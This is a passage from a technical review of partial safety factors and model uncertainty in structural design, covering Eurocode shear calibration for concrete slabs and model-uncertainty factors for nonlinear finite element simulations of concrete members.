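Salehi's factors are close to the accompanying values only because 1.40 happens to be close to 1.22. They suit his walls reasonably well because the formula's error is smaller than the combined scatter of the other variables, which is 0.289. If the formula's error dominated, his factors would be much too small for an engineer to apply directly to the formula's result.

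The table also shows that a lower γRd does not necessarily mean a better formula. The method in the main text has more scatter than Annex K, but its larger bias gives it a lower accompanying factor. When the formula's error dominates, scatter counts for more and Annex K has the lower factor.

### Where 1.5 and 1.15 come from

The Eurocode factors of 1.5 for concrete and 1.15 for reinforcing steel are older than this kind of calculation, but Sýkora and colleagues give a formula from the draft fib Model Code 2020 that reproduces both:

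γM = exp(−1.645 Vf) / [μθ μa μη exp(−αR β √(Vθ² + Va² + Vη² + Vf²))]

The subscript f stands for the material strength, a for the decisive dimension and η for the conversion from test cylinders to the concrete in the structure. The term exp(−1.645 Vf) appears because the designer starts from the characteristic strength. The Model Code derives the concrete factor from short columns that fail by crushing, and the steel factor from beams or slabs in bending. The inputs are:

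| Factor | Source of uncertainty | Bias | V | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γC | Concrete strength in cylinders | 1.18 | 0.10 | 32% |
| γC | Difference between cylinders and structure | 0.95 | 0.12 | 47% |
| γC | Area of the column | 1.00 | 0.04 | 5% |
| γC | Error of the crushing formula | 1.02 | 0.07 | 16% |
| γS | Yield strength of the steel | 1.08 | 0.045 | 31% |
| γS | Effective depth of 200 mm | 0.95 | 0.05 | 38% |
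| γS | Error of the bending formula | 1.09 | 0.045 | 31% |

For concrete, the combined V is 0.176 and exp(3.04 × 0.176) is 1.706. The biases multiply to 1.142, so γC is 1.706/1.142 = 1.49. For steel, the combined V is 0.081, the exponential is 1.279 and the biases multiply to 1.115, so γS is 1.15.

The bias and scatter of the effective depth are calculated from expressions that depend on the depth itself. Sýkora and colleagues list a bias of 1 and a V of 0.04 in their summary of the inputs, but these would give a γS of 1.07, so the published 1.15 must come from the depth-dependent expressions. For an effective depth of 500 mm, these expressions give a γS of 1.08. A shallow slab therefore needs most of the standard factor, while a deep beam has some margin.

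The formula also makes it possible to see how much of each factor allows for the calculation model:

| Formula error included in the calculation | γC | γS |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and scatter | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| Scatter only | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Bias only | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| None | 1.46 | 1.20 |

Leaving out θ lowers γC only from 1.49 to 1.46, because the crushing formula is accurate and most of the uncertainty lies in the concrete of the finished column. For steel, leaving out θ raises γS from 1.15 to 1.20, because the favourable bias of 9% lowers the factor by more than the scatter raises it. In effect, γS includes a γRd of about 0.96.

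This can mislead someone who improves the bending formula. Suppose a researcher includes the strength that steel gains beyond yield, and the new formula has no bias and the same scatter of 0.045. It is more accurate, yet it needs a γS of 1.25. Keeping 1.15 would count the same reserve of strength twice, once in the formula and once in the factor. Even if the scatter fell to 0.03, γS would have to be 1.22.

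An engineer can also take geometric deviations out of γS. The Model Code allows designers to ignore the variation of the effective depth if they subtract 15 mm from its nominal value for ordinary reinforcement. γS is then 1.03 and covers only the steel and the error of the bending formula.

### Separate factors and a joint factor

The Model Code formula combines all the uncertainties into one factor. Calculating γm and γRd separately and multiplying them usually gives a larger factor.

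Independent errors partly cancel. In the column, the concrete and its area have a combined V of 0.161, and the formula has a V of 0.070. Together they give √(0.161² + 0.070²) = 0.176. Multiplying two factors adds their exponents, so if both use an α of 0.8, the result is the same as for a single V of 0.161 + 0.070 = 0.231. The column's resistance would then fall below its design value in about 1 case in 31,000 instead of the intended 1 in 850.

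The accompanying value of α removes most of this excess by reducing the smaller V to 0.4 of its value. The sum becomes 0.161 + 0.028 = 0.189, still slightly above 0.176. The next table compares the methods for the concrete and steel factors and for a steel beam in plastic bending. The steel beam uses the least favourable inputs that Nadolski and Sykora consider common: a mean yield strength 10% above the characteristic value, a V of 0.07 for the steel, and dimensions 1% too small with a V of 0.03.

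| Case | Joint factor | Separate γRd, α = 0.32 | Separate γRd, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete column, crushing | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.77 |
| Reinforced concrete slab, bending | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| Steel beam, plastic bending | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.35 |

A separate γRd with an α of 0.32 makes the design 1% to 4% more conservative in these cases, which is a small increase to accept for knowing what each factor covers. A separate γRd with an α of 0.8, applied on top of a full material factor, makes it 10% to 19% more conservative.

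When the formula's error and the remaining uncertainty are equally large, the separate method is very slightly less conservative than the joint one, adding 1.40 times their common V instead of 1.41 times. Mistaking the dominant error for an accompanying one is a more serious risk. With the scatter of 0.24 that Slobbe and colleagues found for the first-generation shear formula, an analyst who gave the formula's error an α of 0.32 and the rest 0.8 would get a combined factor about 22% too small. Comparing the coefficients of variation before choosing α prevents this mistake.

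With a joint factor, the analyst doesn't have to choose whether to treat model uncertainty as dominant or accompanying, because each variable gets a sensitivity in proportion to its scatter. In the eight-test example, the formula contributes about half of the variance, so its sensitivity is 0.57. The corresponding γRd is 1.20, between the accompanying value of 1.08 and the dominant value of 1.33.

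Nadolski and Sykora use the joint method for steel members and get a γM between 0.97 and 1.21 for plastic bending under uniform moment. For column buckling, the range is 0.95 to 1.17. The buckling formula has twice the scatter, but its bias of 1.15 more than offsets this. Each range is wide mainly because the steel's mean yield strength may be 10% to 25% above the characteristic value, depending on the grade and the producer. They recommend 1.1 for plastic bending and 1.05 for column buckling. Both values are near the middle of their ranges, so they are slightly too low for a producer whose steel barely exceeds its specified strength.

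The formula's share of the uncertainty grows when engineers assess an existing structure, because they can measure its dimensions. For a reinforced concrete slab with a measured effective depth, the Model Code uses a bias of 1 and a V of 0.01 for the depth. The bending formula then accounts for 49% of the variance instead of 31%, and γS falls from 1.15 to 1.04 at the same target reliability. The Model Code also accepts a lower target for existing structures, which reduces the factor to about 0.99, and it recommends using 1.0.

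## Calibrating one factor for many designs: shear in concrete slabs

The calculations so far give a factor for one formula and one set of inputs. A code committee, however, chooses one factor for designs that range from thin floors to thick bridge decks and carry snow, traffic or furniture. With any single value, some of these designs will be safer than the target and others less safe. The aim of reliability-based calibration is to find the value that keeps the full set of designs as close to the target as possible.

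A single factor can fit some designs badly. For concrete beams with stirrups, Sýkora and colleagues calculated a γRd of about 0.9 for weak stirrup reinforcement, 1.1 for moderate and 1.7 for strong. Using 1.1 for all three would make the weakly reinforced beams about 20% stronger than necessary and leave the heavily reinforced ones far short of the target reliability.

According to The Concrete Centre's *Design aids for shear reinforcement*, slabs do not usually contain shear reinforcement, so the concrete and the bending steel have to carry the whole shear force. Slobbe and colleagues calibrated two formulas for this case. The first-generation Eurocode formula is

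V = 0.18 k (100 ρ fc)^(1/3) b d

where ρ is the area of bending steel divided by the area of concrete, fc the concrete strength, b the width and d the effective depth. The factor k = 1 + √(200/d), with a maximum of 2, allows for the size effect, which makes a thick slab weaker per square millimetre than a thin one. Lightly reinforced slabs have a separate lower limit. The other formula is the intermediate one in fib Model Code 2010, which also takes account of how much the slab stretches at mid-depth and how large the stones in the concrete are.

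### A population of slabs

The calibration needs a set of designs that represents what engineers build. For the Eurocode formula, Slobbe and colleagues combined five effective depths from 150 to 750 mm, four characteristic concrete strengths from 20 to 80 N/mm² and three reinforcement ratios from 0.5% to 1.5%, which gives 60 slabs. Each slab carries its permanent load plus either traffic load or two of the following: snow, wind and imposed load. The share of each variable load runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. This gives 9 cases for traffic and 81 for each of the three pairs, so there are 252 load cases per slab and 15,120 designs in total.

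Some of these designs are much more common than others, so each load share has a weight, taken from the National Bureau of Standards study of 1980. The weight is 1.0 for designs in which the variable load makes up 40% of the total. It is 0.93 at 30%, 0.77 at 50%, 0.26 at 20% and 60%, 0.08 at 70%, and zero at 10%, 80% and 90%.

Everything else has equal weight, so a 750 mm slab of very strong concrete counts as much as an ordinary floor. Slobbe and colleagues consider this acceptable for their purpose and recommend better weights where data are available. Equal weighting had little effect on the result for the Eurocode formula but a large effect on the Model Code result.

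### Working backwards from the slab to the load

An engineer normally starts with the loads and chooses a slab to carry them. Doing this thousands of times by computer produces some slabs that nobody would build. Slobbe and colleagues instead fixed the slab, calculated its design resistance and found the loads that would require exactly that resistance.

A strip of slab 1 m wide, with an effective depth of 300 mm, 1% of reinforcement and a characteristic concrete strength of 40 N/mm², has a shear resistance of 335 kN by the Eurocode formula. Dividing by 1.5 gives a design resistance of 224 kN. The partial factor is 1.35 for both permanent load and traffic, so the two characteristic shear forces must add up to 224/1.35 = 166 kN. If traffic makes up 40% of the load, the permanent load contributes 99 kN and the traffic 66 kN.

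The resulting design only just passes the code check. Real slabs often have some margin because engineers round dimensions up. In a separate run, Slobbe and colleagues assumed that the loads use only 95% of the design resistance, and the calibrated factor fell by 5%.

### The reliability of each design

The next step is to replace the fixed values with random variables and calculate β for each design. The slab fails when θR × VR is less than θE × VE, where VR is the resistance from the formula, VE is the shear force, and θR and θE are the errors in calculating them. These are the main inputs:

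| Quantity | Mean | Scatter |
|---|---|---|
| θR, Eurocode formula | 1.137 | V = 0.238 |
| θR, Model Code 2010 formula | 1.34 | V = 0.19 |
| Concrete strength | Set so that 5% of results fall below the characteristic value | V = 0.15 |
| Effective depth | Nominal depth + 10 mm | Standard deviation 10 mm |
| Permanent load | Nominal value | V = 0.10 |
| Heaviest traffic load in a year | Set from the characteristic value | V = 0.075 |
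| Error of the traffic load model | 1.0 | V = 0.14 |
| θE, error of the calculated shear force | 1.0 | V = 0.10 |

Both sets of θR statistics come from the 744 tests in the ACI-DAfStb collection, after the filtering described earlier. Slobbe and colleagues believe the collection has too few large, lightly reinforced members, but they know of no better one.

The loads are yearly maxima, so the target is also yearly. EN 1990 treats an annual β of 4.7 as equivalent to a β of 3.8 over 50 years. The annual value corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million. Over 50 independent years this adds up to about 65 in a million, which is close to the probability for a β of 3.8.

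For each design, a computer then searches for the most likely combination of values that causes failure, as in the steel beam example at the start, and calculates β from it.

### Choosing the factor

At this point there are 15,120 values of β for one trial value of the partial factor. Slobbe and colleagues combined them into a single score:

score = Σ w (β − 4.7)²

Here w is the weight of each design, and the best factor is the one with the lowest score. Changing the factor changes every design resistance, so the computer has to find new loads and a new β for each slab on every trial.

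Squaring the difference treats a slab that is too safe as being just as bad as one that is equally unsafe. A collapse usually costs far more than some extra concrete, so Slobbe and colleagues also tried a lopsided score:

4.35 (β − 4.7) + exp(−4.35 (β − 4.7)) − 1

A slab scores 5.6 on this scale if its β is 0.5 below the target, and 1.3 if its β is 0.5 above. Even so, the best factor rose only from 1.53 to 1.59.

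The full calculation took about an hour. Repeating it with only the 300 mm slab from the example, under the same 252 load cases, took less than a minute and gave practically the same factor. The factors agree because the calculation uses the same θR for every slab, which leaves the loads as the main source of differences in β. If the Eurocode formula is less safe for thick slabs than for thin ones, the calibration cannot detect it, however many depths it includes.

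### The result for the Eurocode formula

The best factor for the Eurocode formula is 1.53, but it cannot be compared directly with the code's 1.5 because Slobbe and colleagues first multiply the formula's result by a representative θ of about 0.85. They chose this θ so that 5% of slabs are weaker than the characteristic resistance. The code has no such multiplier, so its representative θ is effectively 1.0. The design depends only on the ratio of the factor to θ, which is 1.53/0.85 = 1.80 here and 1.5 in the code. The code's factor would therefore have to rise by 20% to reach the target.

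Slobbe and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for this gap. They did not have enough information about how the code allows for model uncertainty. Their conclusion also depends on the tests being representative of real slabs.

For slabs that carry traffic, the best factor in the code's format is 1.88. When engineers use a factor of 1.5, the annual β is about 3.9, according to a rough estimate that treats all the variables as lognormal. The notional probability of failure is then roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, compared with a target of 1 in 770,000.

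The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the target. JCSS recommends an annual β of 4.2 for the same class of structure, partly because years are not independent, since a slab that is weak this year will also be weak next year. Slobbe and colleagues ran a case with a target of 4.2, but for the Eurocode's lowest reliability class, in which designers also reduce the loads by 10%. Without that reduction, their result corresponds to a factor of 1.31 in their format and 1.55 in the code's. The existing 1.5 would therefore be nearly sufficient under the JCSS target.

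### What a more accurate formula is worth

The best factor for the Model Code formula is 1.36 with a representative θ of 1.08, based on concretes of 20 and 40 N/mm². This formula gives design resistances about 13% higher on average than the recalibrated Eurocode formula for the same target reliability.

The gain comes from the smaller scatter. Suppose that slabs of a certain design have an average strength of 200 kN:

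| Step | Eurocode formula | Model Code 2010 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction (200 divided by the bias) | 176 kN | 149 kN |
| Multiplied by the representative θ | 149 kN | 160 kN |
| Divided by the best factor | 98 kN | 117 kN |

The Model Code formula predicts a lower strength but allows a higher design resistance, because the calibration corrects for bias and the formula's errors vary less from slab to slab. The design resistance is 20% higher in this example, compared with 13% on average. This example probably differs from the average because the two formulas respond differently to depth and reinforcement, and so give different average strengths for some slabs.

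The first-generation Eurocode, with its factor of 1.5, also allows 176/1.5 = 117 kN for this slab. Engineers have in effect been using a design resistance that the better formula would justify, but that the Eurocode formula is not accurate enough to support.

The advantage of the Model Code formula disappears when the population includes concretes of 60 and 80 N/mm². The best factor rises to 1.50 and the representative θ falls to 0.96. Together, these changes lower every design resistance by about 19%, which more than cancels the 13% gain.

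The cause is an abrupt drop in the formula's predicted resistance at a concrete strength of 70 N/mm², although real slabs of 69.9 and 70.1 N/mm² are practically the same. Concrete with a characteristic strength of 60 N/mm² has an average strength of about 77 N/mm², so the designer's calculation is probably below the drop while the reliability calculation is mostly above it. Slobbe and colleagues call the drop a flaw in the formula. A committee could remove it or calibrate a separate factor for strong concrete. Using 1.50 for everything would make the design of ordinary floors needlessly conservative because of a problem that affects only strong concrete.

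### Which choices matter

Under traffic load, θR accounts for about 70% of the variance in the safety margin, regardless of traffic's share of the load. When two variable loads act together, θR accounts for between about 25% and 75%, and the percentage is lowest where those loads are largest. θR nearly always accounts for more than 90% of the variance due to the resistance variables.

These figures show how rough the fixed Eurocode values of α are. An αR of 0.8 implies that resistance accounts for 64% of the variance in every design. Slobbe and colleagues found this very inaccurate for most of their designs, particularly those with two large variable loads.

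They repeated the calibration with other assumptions, each time starting from the reference value of 1.53:

| Change | Best factor |
|---|---|
| More detailed Eurocode rule for combining loads | 1.51 |
| Traffic load only | 1.59 |
| All loads except traffic | 1.42 |
| No allowance for error in the calculated shear force | 1.42 |
| Highest reliability class (β of 5.2, loads 10% higher) | 1.62 |
| Lowest reliability class (β of 4.2, loads 10% lower) | 1.46 |

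All of these lie within about 7% of the reference value, which supports using one factor for all loads and reliability classes. Leaving out the error in the calculated shear force lowers the factor, so a committee that forgets this error, or assumes the load factors already cover it, will set the factor unsafely low.

The scatter assigned to θR matters more than any of these choices. For the Eurocode formula, one research group reported a V of 0.21 in one paper and 0.28 in another, compared with 0.238 here. By the same rough lognormal estimate, with the bias unchanged, the factor for slabs under traffic would be about 10% lower with 0.21 and nearly 20% higher with 0.28. For the Model Code formula, other groups found 0.19, 0.14 and 0.11, and the lowest value would reduce the factor by about a quarter. Slobbe and colleagues attribute the differences to the choice of tests and the assumed probability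 distribution.

The assumed effective depth also affects the factor. The calibration uses JCSS data in which the effective depth is on average 10 mm more than the nominal value. In the fib Model Code 2020 inputs for reinforcing steel, it is about 10 mm less for a 200 mm depth. Changing from 10 mm more to 10 mm less would reduce the average strength of the 300 mm slab by about 5% and raise the factor by about as much.

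Slobbe and colleagues accept that every calibration, including their own, is somewhat arbitrary until engineers agree on a common set of inputs. They published their computer code, so a committee that prefers other inputs can rerun the calculation.

They also tested a format with two factors. It divides the concrete strength inside the cube root by 1.39, then divides the whole resistance by a second factor that covers the formula's error and the dimensions. The best value for the second factor is 1.37. This gives the same design resistance as a single factor of 1.53, but lets the reader see what each factor covers.

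### The 2023 formula

The 2023 concrete Eurocode, EN 1992-1-1, replaces the formula itself. Miguel, Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *Shear Resistance of Members Without Shear Reinforcement*, trace the old one to a formula that Zsutty fitted to beam tests in 1968. Pérez Caldentey (2025), in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, gives four reasons for the change:

- The old formula underestimates the size effect.
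- It is too conservative for members in tension.
- It ignores the shear span, which can make it unsafe for slender beams.
- It comes from tests with point loads on simply supported beams, which do not represent most real structures.

The size effect and the shear span bear directly on the calibration, because they mean that θR is not the same for all slabs.

The new formula comes from the critical shear crack theory. A slab without stirrups fails along one diagonal crack. The crack's rough faces interlock and transfer shear, but they transfer less as the crack opens. The crack's width increases with the strain in the bending steel and the depth of the slab. The theory therefore consists of two relations, one for the shear stress that the crack can transfer at a given strain, and one for the strain that a given load produces. The predicted failure load is the one that satisfies both.

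For a slab without axial force, solving the two relations together gives a formula much like the old one. Miguel and colleagues write the version in the final draft, before any partial factor, as

V = 0.6 (100 ρ fc ddg / d)^(1/3) b d

where ddg represents the roughness of the crack. It is 16 mm plus the size of the largest stones that the specification guarantees, up to a maximum of 40 mm. The formula applies where the shear span is at least four times the effective depth. For shorter spans the resistance increases, by 12% at twice the effective depth.

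The depth now appears inside the cube root. When the effective depth of a slab with 1% reinforcement increases from 300 to 750 mm, the calculated shear stress at failure falls by 26%, compared with 17% in the old formula. Cracks in strong concrete tend to run through the stones instead of around them, which leaves smoother faces. The draft accounts for this by gradually reducing the contribution of the stones above 60 N/mm², which gives a smoother transition than in Model Code 2010.

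The error in the calculated resistance can be smaller than the errors in the two relations behind it, as Yu (2023) found for the punching version of the theory in *Reliability analysis and partial safety format calibration*, a doctoral thesis at EPFL. The slab formula shows why. If the crack can transfer 10% more stress than assumed, the slab carries more load, but the extra load strains the steel and opens the crack further, so the resistance rises by only about 6.6%. An error of 10% in the strain changes the resistance by only about 3%. If the errors in the two relations are independent and each has a V of 0.15, the slab's resistance has a V of about 0.11.

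### The factor for shear and its critics

The 2023 code uses the new formula with γV, the separate shear factor of 1.4 described earlier. Annex A assumes a V of 0.107 for the new formula's error, less than half the 0.238 that Slobbe and colleagues found for the old one. The physical theory probably accounts for part of the improvement, but the two values are directly comparable only if they come from the same tests.

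*Reliability of the next generation of EN 1991-1-1* (2021) reports on a German research project that checked the reliability of the new rules while they were still in draft. Despite its title, it concerns the concrete code, EN 1992-1-1. The researchers took the statistics of model uncertainty from test collections and found that model uncertainty largely determines the safety level. The reliability index was about 3.8 for one-way shear and 4.0 for punching, against a target of 3.8 over 50 years. However, the draft rules missed the target for concrete stronger than about 40 N/mm².

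This result is reassuring for floors in buildings, which mostly use concrete of 20 to 40 N/mm². It is less reassuring for slab bridges, where Slobbe and colleagues give a typical range of 30 to 70 N/mm². Any changes the committee made after the 2021 draft could have improved or worsened these figures.

The method behind γV has also drawn criticism because it uses the straight-line approximation of Annex D. In the German project, an approximation of this kind gave reliability indices about 25% lower than those from three methods that were more exact, so the researchers stopped using it.

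*Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* reports examples in which the Annex A method overestimates β, an error on the unsafe side. In one example with three variables and a factor of 1.60, the method gave a β of 4.29, while a detailed simulation gave 3.57. In another, the values were 4.98 and 4.56. Part of the difference arises because the examples use normal distributions, in which very low strengths are more likely than in the lognormal distribution behind the Annex A formula. Neither example is a shear calculation, so they do not show that 1.4 is too low, but Feiri and colleagues recommend thoroughly verifying the factors in the annex.

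## When the calculation is a computer simulation

A computer simulation leaves many choices to the person running it, so two engineers who simulate the same slab usually get different strengths, whereas they would get the same strength from the same shear formula. The model uncertainty θ of a simulation therefore has to cover those choices as well as the simplifications in the theory.

### How a simulation finds the strength

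Nonlinear finite element analysis divides the structure into a mesh of small elements. For each element, a material law gives the stress in the concrete or steel at a given strain. The program adds the load in small steps and, at each step, solves for the displacements at which the internal stresses balance the load. When an element cracks or yields, it loses stiffness and its neighbours carry more of the load. The calculated strength is the highest load the simulation reaches.

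The method can deal with shapes that no formula covers, such as a wall with an irregular opening, but the result depends on several decisions:

- **Concrete in tension.** Cracked concrete still grips the bars between the cracks and stiffens the member. Analysts usually represent this effect by changing the law for concrete in tension. In a brittle law the stress drops to zero at cracking, in a plastic law it stays at the tensile strength, and in a linear softening law it falls gradually.
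- **Shear across cracks.** The shear retention factor is the fraction of the concrete's shear stiffness that remains after cracking. It is hard to determine, and common values run from 0.1 to 0.3.
- **The mesh.** Large elements blur the stresses near corners and openings. In softening concrete, damage also tends to concentrate in a single row of elements, so the result can depend on their size.
- **Missing data.** Test reports seldom give the tensile strength of the concrete, so analysts estimate it from the compressive strength.
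- **The end of the analysis.** The program stops when it cannot find a balanced state. The member may have collapsed, or the numerical procedure may have failed at a load that the real member could carry.

The program matters too, because two programs can implement the same law differently.

### Eighteen predictions for one wall

A group at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy has measured how much these decisions matter. Castaldo, Gino and colleagues (2020), in *Resistance model uncertainty in non-linear finite element analyses*, simulated concrete walls that laboratories had pushed back and forth until they failed, as an earthquake would. They ran each wall in two programs, with three tension laws and three settings of the shear retention factor, which makes 18 predictions per wall. One wall, 2 m wide and 4 m high, failed at 359 kN. The first program gave these strengths:

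| Tension law | Shear retention 0.1 | Retention fitted to the test | Shear retention 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle | 378 kN | 386 kN | 437 kN |
| Linear softening | 363 kN | 369 kN | 408 kN |
| Plastic | 512 kN | 522 kN | 563 kN |

The second program gave 368 to 494 kN. All 18 predictions are above the measured strength, by between 1% and 57%.

For other members, the program matters more than the material law. In a companion study of members loaded in their own plane, *Assessment of the Partial Safety Factor Related to Resistance Model Uncertainties*, Castaldo, Gino and colleagues (2020) ran three programs with the same three tension laws. For one panel loaded in shear, the ratio of tested to predicted strength was 0.73 to 0.75 in the first program, 0.90 in the second and 1.28 in the third. If the panel's real strength were 100 kN, the first program would predict about 135 kN and the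 third 78 kN.

### The global resistance format

In ordinary design, the engineer checks each cross-section separately. A simulation gives the strength of the whole structure, including its ability to shift load from a weak part to a stronger one. The fib Model Codes therefore compare that strength with the total design load. Castaldo, Gino and Mancini (2021), in *Nonlinear Numerical Analyses of Reinforced Concrete Structures*, describe this global resistance format, in which the design resistance is

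Rd = R / (γR γRd)

R is the simulated strength of the structure. γR covers scatter in the material properties and, in some versions, the dimensions, while γRd covers the error of the simulation.

fib Model Code 2010 offers several ways to allow for the materials. In the simplest, the analyst runs one simulation with 1.1 times the characteristic yield strength of the steel and 0.85 times the characteristic strength of the concrete, then divides the result by 1.27. This factor includes both γR and γRd. The numbers reproduce the familiar material factors. If the steel governs, the characteristic strength is in effect divided by 1.27/1.1 = 1.15, and if the concrete governs, by 1.27/0.85 = 1.49.

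A second method estimates the scatter from two simulations, one with mean strengths (Rm) and one with characteristic strengths (Rk):

VR = ln(Rm/Rk) / 1.65 and γR = exp(αR β VR)

Suppose the two simulations give 600 and 500 kN. VR is then 0.11, and with the usual αR of 0.8 and β of 3.8, γR is 1.40. The design resistance is 600/1.40 = 429 kN before the analyst applies γRd. Bakeer (2022) argues in *The theory of homogeneity of nonlinear structural systems* that this method suits only certain concrete structures, because it assumes a constant sensitivity factor for resistance. In a masonry wall that buckles, for example, uncertainty in the stiffness affects both the load effect and the resistance.

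The analyst can also run many simulations with randomly sampled properties, or a single one with design strengths. The single run takes little computing time, but it can predict the wrong type of failure. Dividing the concrete strength by 1.5 and the steel strength by only 1.15 may make the simulated beam crush when the real one would fail by yielding of the steel. Castaldo, Gino and Mancini (2019), in *Safety formats for non-linear finite element analysis of reinforced concrete structures*, propose running two preliminary simulations before applying any of these methods, and using a factor for material scatter that depends on the type of failure.

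The recommended values of γRd are low. The first-generation Eurocode for concrete bridges uses 1.06, which multiplied by a γR of 1.2 gives the overall factor of 1.27. Model Code 2010 links γRd to how thoroughly the analyst has validated the simulation. It allows 1.0 only where there is evidence of validation in the actual design conditions, according to *Assessment of the resistance model uncertainties in plane stress NLFEA* (Gino, Castaldo and colleagues, 2019).

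In 2012, Sýkora and colleagues called a γRd of 1.06 rather low. As a very rough approximation for simulations of concrete structures, they suggested a bias of 1.0 and a scatter of 0.2. With these values, the usual formula gives a γRd of about 1.3 if the simulation error accompanies a larger uncertainty and about 1.85 if it is the dominant uncertainty. In the example above, raising γRd from 1.06 to 1.3 lowers the design resistance from 405 to 330 kN.

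### The Turin studies

The Turin group has since replaced the rough approximation with figures for particular types of member. In each study, the researchers collect published tests and simulate every specimen with several combinations of program and material law, which they call modelling hypotheses. They then divide the measured strength by each prediction.

The researchers use a Bayesian method to get a single pair of values for bias and scatter. They take the ratios from each combination in turn as the prior and the results of all the other combinations as new data. The update gives an adjusted distribution for each combination, and they average the means and standard deviations of these distributions. In the study of cyclic loading, the mean ratios of the 18 combinations ranged from 0.77 to 0.98 before the update and from 0.83 to 0.93 after it, with a final average of 0.88.

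The update pulls the combinations towards each other, but it doesn't make any of them more accurate. An engineer who uses the combination with a mean of 0.77 will still overestimate strength by about 30%, however well another program performs. The simulations also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the 306 ratios in the cyclic study come from only 17 walls.

The table shows the results for a β of 3.8. The dominant factor for plane members follows from the published bias and scatter.

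| Members | Tests | Simulations | Bias | Scatter | γRd, accompanying | γRd, dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane members, load increased to failure | 21 | 189 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Walls under cyclic loading | 17 | 306 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.33 | 1.69 |
| Slender columns | 40 | 360 | 1.04 | 0.18 | 1.19 | 1.65 |

**Plane members.** The specimens were 20 shear panels, deep beams and walls, with nine combinations for each. The bias of 1.01 looks too high, because the 180 ratios that Castaldo and colleagues tabulate average 0.95. The update raised the mean for all nine combinations, including one that rose from 1.07 to 1.10 although the other eight averaged 0.93. An update of this kind should give a value between the prior and the new data, and Castaldo and colleagues don't explain the difference. Pooling the tabulated ratios gives a bias of 0.95, a scatter of 0.13 and an accompanying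 factor of about 1.23 instead of 1.15.

For cyclic loading, the average after the update agrees with the plain average of the ratios. The bias is on the unsafe side mainly because of the plastic tension law, which overestimated strength in both programs. Castaldo and colleagues included the brittle and plastic laws as outer bounds and describe them as non-physical, but they gave all 18 combinations equal weight. The 12 combinations without the plastic law have a mean of about 0.93, which lowers the factor from 1.33 to about 1.25. Whether the published value is appropriate therefore depends on how many engineers would use a plastic law, which nobody has measured.

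Gino, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *Model uncertainty in non-linear numerical analyses of slender reinforced concrete members*, simulated columns ranging from ordinary building columns to members far more slender than tall bridge piers. They used three programs, ADINA, DIANA and OpenSees, with three tension laws. The choice of program affected the calculated strength most, and the tension law made little difference.

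They also tried adding the JCSS values for buckling, a bias of 1.4 and a scatter of 0.25, as further prior information. This raised the bias to 1.13 and the scatter to 0.22, giving an accompanying factor of 1.16 and a dominant factor of 1.73. The JCSS bias comes from older calculations that left out favourable effects, such as the strength concrete gains when steel links confine it. The new simulations include those effects, so the JCSS values are for a different calculation, and the results in the table, which exclude them, are the better guide.

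For these columns, the simulation error probably dominates. Its scatter of 0.18 is larger than the usual 0.15 for concrete strength and much larger than the 0.05 for steel. If the materials alone give a column's strength a scatter of 0.12, treating the simulation error as accompanying rather than dominant gives a total factor of 1.72, compared with 1.86 for a joint factor covering both uncertainties. Gino and colleagues accept the accompanying values of 1.16 to 1.19 but warn that the simulation error may become dominant. They mention a single global factor as an alternative.

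### Ultra-high-performance concrete beams

Simwanda and Sykora (2024) applied the Turin method to a much stronger type of concrete in *Resistance Model Uncertainty in Non-Linear Numerical Analyses of Ultra-High-Performance Reinforced Concrete Beams*. They took 34 pairs of tested and simulated bending strengths from six publications and treated each publication as one modelling hypothesis. They concluded that the bias is about 1.0 and the scatter about 0.05, which gives a γRd of 1.06 when model uncertainty is treated as an accompanying variable.

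The published scatter is probably too low, because several of the averages in the study do not match the ratios beside them. For one publication, the four ratios lie between 1.06 and 1.11, but the stated mean is 1.03. Pooling all 34 ratios gives a mean of 1.04 and a scatter of about 0.09. The accompanying factor hardly changes, at 1.07, because the higher bias offsets the larger scatter. If the simulation error dominated, the factor would be about 1.25 with the pooled figures and 1.16 with the published ones.

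Two specimen names also appear under two different publications, so the 34 results may come from fewer than 34 beams. Simwanda and Sykora expect the scatter to rise with a larger and more varied set of tests. Still, the simulations did much better than simplified formulas for this material, which often have a scatter above 0.30.

### Predictions made after the test

In all these studies, the analysts knew the measured strength before they ran their simulations, so they could adjust their modelling choices until the answer looked right. The Turin researchers openly fitted the linear softening law to each test, and in the cyclic study they also fitted one of the three settings of the shear retention factor. For columns loaded exactly along their axis, Gino and colleagues introduced a small eccentricity of 1/500 of the column's length after a calibration.

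An engineer designing a new structure has no test result to fit the simulation to. If fitting improves the agreement between simulation and test, the published scatter understates the error this engineer will face.

The Turin data allow a partial check, because only some combinations contain fitted values. In the first program of the cyclic study, the fitted softening law with a retention factor of 0.1 gave a mean ratio of 0.97 and a scatter of 0.07, while the brittle law, which involves no fitting, gave 0.98 and 0.08. Fitting the retention factor as well gave 0.94 and 0.08, slightly worse than leaving it at 0.1. In the second program, the fitted softening law reduced the scatter from about 0.15 to 0.12. Fitting these two properties therefore had little effect on the predicted strength in the first program and a moderate effect in the second.

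The check does not test the choices that all the combinations share. Castaldo and colleagues calibrated the mesh separately for each wall and program, so even the brittle results reflect some hindsight. The publications used in the study of ultra-high-performance concrete may add another bias, because researchers are more likely to publish a simulation that agrees with their test.

Blind prediction contests avoid this problem because entrants receive a description of a specimen and submit their predictions before they know the test result. One contest, reported by Jaeger and Marti in 2009, concerned the shear strength of reinforced concrete slabs. From this and similar exercises, Sýkora and colleagues give a mean ratio of measured to predicted shear strength of about 1.15, so the typical entry underestimated the strength. The scatter was usually between 0.05 and 0.3 but reached 0.6 in exceptional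 cases. With that mean, a scatter of 0.3 would need a dominant γRd of about 2.2.

Model uncertainty depends heavily on the type of failure. Sýkora and colleagues also reproduce 2011 estimates by Schlune and colleagues, which were based on contests, joint exercises and engineering judgement. For bending failures in which the steel yields, the scatter is 0.05 to 0.15 and the mean 1.0 to 1.2. For shear failures in which the concrete crushes, the scatter is 0.2 to 0.4 and the mean can be as low as 0.7.

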